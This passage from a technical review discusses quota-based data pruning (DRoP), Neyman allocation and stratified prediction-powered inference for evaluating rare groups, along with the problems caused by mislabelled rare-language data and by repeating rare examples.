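(n₀ / σ₀) e^(−z₀²/2) = (n₁ / σ₁) e^(−z₁²/2).

Here n is the number of examples in a class, σ is its standard deviation, and z is the distance from its centre to the dividing point, in standard deviations. If n₀/σ₀ equals n₁/σ₁, the curves cross where z is the same for both classes, so their error rates are equal. The wide class has twice the standard deviation, so it needs twice as many examples. A neural network has no such simple measure of class width, so DRoP uses error rates instead.

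The same model shows why picking only hard examples may not help. Removing the examples nearest each class's centre leaves both curves unchanged near where they cross, so the dividing point hardly moves.

On CIFAR-100, DRoP removed half of the training images and raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%. Average accuracy fell by less than six percentage points. Keeping all the images but giving more weight to difficult classes during training raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

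The classes in CIFAR-100 are equally common, so this result concerns difficult classes rather than rare ones. Vysogorets and colleagues then made another image set unbalanced, with up to 20 times as many pictures in the largest class as in the smallest. DRoP again did better than selecting the hardest examples, both on average and for the weakest classes. In almost every comparison, it also left smaller gaps between classes than training on the full unbalanced set did.

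On Waterbirds, DRoP set quotas for groups instead of classes. Its worst-group accuracy was about as high as that of several methods that are more complicated and train on all the data. But average accuracy dropped sharply when DRoP kept 40% or less of the images, because it had removed most of the images in the common groups.

### How many tests should a rare group get?

Evaluators face a similar choice when they can afford only a limited number of tests. A random sample gives each group about its natural share, so a group that makes up 1% of inputs gets about ten tests in 1,000. Neyman allocation, an old method from survey statistics, instead makes the number of tests for group h proportional to

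Nₕ × Sₕ,

where Nₕ is the size of the group and Sₕ is the standard deviation of its results. For tests that the model either passes or fails, Sₕ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. This allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate for a given number of tests.

Suppose that 99% of inputs fail 0.1% of the time and the other 1% fail 20% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.032 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the group shares gives 0.0313 for the common group and 0.004 for the rare one, so the rare group should get 0.004 / 0.0353, or about 11%, of the tests. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, for 1,000 tests. The true failure rates are 0.3% overall and 20% in the rare group.

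| Allocation | Tests in the rare group | Error in the overall rate | Error in the rare group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 0.16 | 12.6 |
| Neyman | 113 | 0.11 | 3.8 |
| Equal | 500 | 0.14 | 1.8 |

Neyman allocation is best for estimating the overall rate, but sampling equal numbers from each group works better for the rare group. In this example, it also works better than proportional allocation for the overall rate.

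Neyman allocation requires knowing roughly how often each group fails, which is often what the evaluator wants to find out. Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that the rare group fails once in 100,000 times. The formula then gives that group a single test, and the typical error in the overall rate grows to 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.17 under simple random sampling. The single test has an 80% chance of passing, and if it passes, the evaluator will estimate the overall failure rate at about 0.1%, a third of its true value.

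In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated an image model's accuracy on a wide range of classification tasks. They divided the images into ten strata using the model's own confidence or that of a stronger model. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision. On another task, which used frames from a computer game environment, it did not reduce the number of labels needed.

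Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one task, it gave too few labels to images the model was confident about, even though the model's accuracy on them varied considerably. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation only when confidence scores closely match accuracy.

### Combining human and automatic ratings

Evaluators of language models often have many ratings from another model and a few from people, and prediction-powered inference combines the two. Suppose an automatic rater accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People also rate 200 of these answers and accept 70% of them, while the automatic rater accepts 78% of the same 200. Its acceptance rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 8 points from 80% gives an estimate of 72% for all the answers.

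In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) make this correction separately in each stratum, since an automatic rater may be accurate on simple factual questions and poor on open-ended ones. The overall estimate is

Σ wₖ [yₖ + λₖ(Fₖ − fₖ)],

where wₖ is the stratum's share of all answers and yₖ the average human rating in the stratum. The average automatic rating is fₖ for the answers that people rated and Fₖ for the whole stratum. The factor λₖ is larger where automatic ratings are a better guide to human ones. At zero, the method ignores the automatic rater in that stratum.

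Fisch and colleagues also derived the best number of human ratings for each stratum. Their rule works like Neyman allocation, except that Sₖ now measures how much human ratings vary after subtracting λₖ times the automatic rating. A stratum where the automatic rater is reliable therefore needs few human ratings, even if answer quality varies a lot within it.

The tests covered summaries, answers with cited sources and photographs of galaxies, each divided into ten strata by the automatic rater's scores. For the summaries, 300 human ratings gave about as precise an average with the method as 600 did without it. Compared with using human ratings alone, prediction-powered inference without strata narrowed the confidence interval by about 10% for the summaries, 20% for the answers and 25% for the galaxies. Adding strata increased these reductions to as much as about 20%, 30% and 35%.

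A 20% narrower interval is equivalent to collecting about 1.6 times as many ratings, so the doubling on the summaries may not be typical. In a simulation where the strata were alike, stratification brought no benefit.

These comparisons combine the gain from stratified sampling with the gain from correcting the automatic ratings. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers from three collections and ratings of 19 question-answering systems. After they divided the answers into ten strata by automatic score and sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, the best simple correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5.3%.

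Liu and colleagues also used a first batch of human ratings to decide how many more to collect in each stratum. A cautious version of this method reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests with the preference data. The 95% confidence intervals for the 19 systems were also too narrow, containing the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling and a simple average of the human ratings, weighted by stratum size.

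This advice suits an evaluator who wants a precise overall average, but it does little for a rare group. With 300 human ratings, a group that makes up 1% of answers would get about three, however narrow the confidence interval for the whole system. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs about 300 tests of that group alone, without a failure, to show that its failure rate is below 1%. Proportional sampling would require about 30,000 tests in total to reach that number, while setting a quota for the group would require far fewer.

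### Comparing the methods

| Method | Result for rare or weak groups | Result for the average or for cost | Labels it needs | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific supports | No gain measured | 39% to 91.5% fewer combinations | Item names | Up to 100,000 transactions |
| Language-specific filters | No detailed results for the rarest languages | 0.9 to 3.9 points above no filter | Language of each page | Models with 1.5 billion parameters |
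| Difficulty bins | Better than random in 4 of 10 datasets, worse in 4 | No single figure | None for groups | Image and text classifiers |
| Equal numbers from each group | Better than random in 7 of 10 datasets, worse in 3 | No single figure | Group of each example | Image and text classifiers |
| DRoP | 9.6 points higher for the worst class | Under 6 points lower | Class or group of each example | Image classifiers |
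| Neyman allocation | More tests for groups that fail often | Anything from ten times as efficient to worse than random | Strata and estimated failure rates | Image classifiers |
| Stratified prediction-powered inference | No gain measured | As few as half the human ratings | Automatic scores | Up to 16,743 rated items |

The two methods with the clearest gains for weak groups, DRoP and keeping equal numbers from each group, set quotas for groups that the developer has already identified. Strata based on difficulty or automatic scores are easier to create, but they may not match any group that matters. The evidence for quotas comes from classifiers far smaller than current language models. FineWeb2's experiments were larger, but they mostly measured whether filtering improves a language's average score, which can hide poor results on its rare dialects and subjects.

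Pruning and interpretability have partial equivalents of stratification. For example, the pruning method REAP does not penalize an expert for handling few tokens, and in interpretability, sparse autoencoders can be trained on a chosen subject. Neither method sets a quota for each group.

### When nobody knows the groups

A quota cannot protect a group that nobody has identified. In the chest X-ray study, a quota for collapsed lungs would mostly have added X-rays of patients who already had a drain, because the labels did not distinguish them from untreated patients.

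Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether difficulty scores could find rare groups without labels. They measured average precision, which is high when a ranking puts the rare examples near the top. On Waterbirds, ranking pictures by how often the model learned and then forgot them gave an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. The same score was much less useful on MetaShift, a more varied set of photographs, where it gave 35.9% and a random order gave 30.4%. Scores based on an example's distance from the centre of its cluster or class were close to random on the three more realistic datasets.

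For developers without group labels, Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest keeping the hardest examples, as long as the selected set is large enough to match the average accuracy of a random selection. This can help, but in their tests with 40% of the data, it lowered worst-group accuracy on three of the ten datasets.

Evaluations that use automatic scores have a similar weakness. If the automatic rater accepts a rare kind of harmful answer with high confidence, that answer will be placed in a stratum of apparently good ones. A person is then less likely to see the answer if the method assigns fewer human ratings to strata where the rater's confidence is high.

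### When the labels are wrong

Mislabelled examples look difficult, so a method that favours difficult examples will also select them. Dharmasiri and colleagues removed the hardest 3% of examples before selecting from the rest. This improved worst-group accuracy in several very small selections, such as 2% or 5% of Waterbirds. But a difficulty cutoff cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled rare cases, so it may remove some of the cases it is meant to protect.

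Labels for rare groups are especially likely to be wrong. If a language makes up a share x of the web, the share of pages labelled as that language that are really in it is

x × r / (x × r + (1 − x) × q),

where r is the share of the language's pages that the identifier recognizes and q is the share of other pages that it mislabels as that language. Suppose the language makes up one page in 100,000, and the identifier recognizes 95% of its pages and mislabels only one other page in 10,000. Less than 9% of the pages with that label would be in the language.

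Penedo and colleagues found even worse cases. Native speakers read 2,000 pages labelled as Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, and only 2.1% were in Gilaki. The researchers then kept only pages that contained at least one word typical of the language or had a web address related to it. This filter retained 95% of the real Gilaki pages and raised the share of pages in Gilaki to 27%. For Bavarian, the share of correctly labelled pages rose from 69% to 95%, but for Moroccan Arabic it rose only from 1.8% to 4.1%.

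A quota for Gilaki based on the original labels would have been filled almost entirely with text in other languages. Even correctly labeled text may come from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

DRoP has a related problem because it sets quotas from measured error rates, which makes the quotas least reliable for the rarest classes. If a class has only five held-out examples and the model gets four right, the measured error rate is 20%, but that figure is typically off by about 18 percentage points.

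### When there are too few examples

The quotas in DRoP and the equal-numbers method remove common examples without copying rare ones. Developers who need to keep more of their data may repeat the rare examples instead. If a group has ten examples and the developer wants it to make up 1% of a million training records, each example must appear 1,000 times. The model may then memorize those ten without learning to handle new cases from the group.

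None of these studies varied only how often rare examples were repeated, but two provide partial evidence. Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so models trained on 2% of the data saw each example 50 times as often as in ordinary training. Models trained on very small selections of the hardest examples did badly, which the researchers cite earlier work to explain as either overfitting or poor coverage. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because on Waterbirds and a dataset of city cars, models trained on the hardest examples were often less accurate on the worst group than models trained on random ones, even when the selections were the same size and had the same number of examples from each group.

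Penedo and colleagues repeated some documents up to ten times in their training data, choosing them by how many copies had existed on the web and how often documents with that many copies passed the filters. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points in the six languages with detailed results. Moderate repetition of ordinary documents can evidently help, but they did not choose these documents for being rare, and they repeated them far fewer than 1,000 times.
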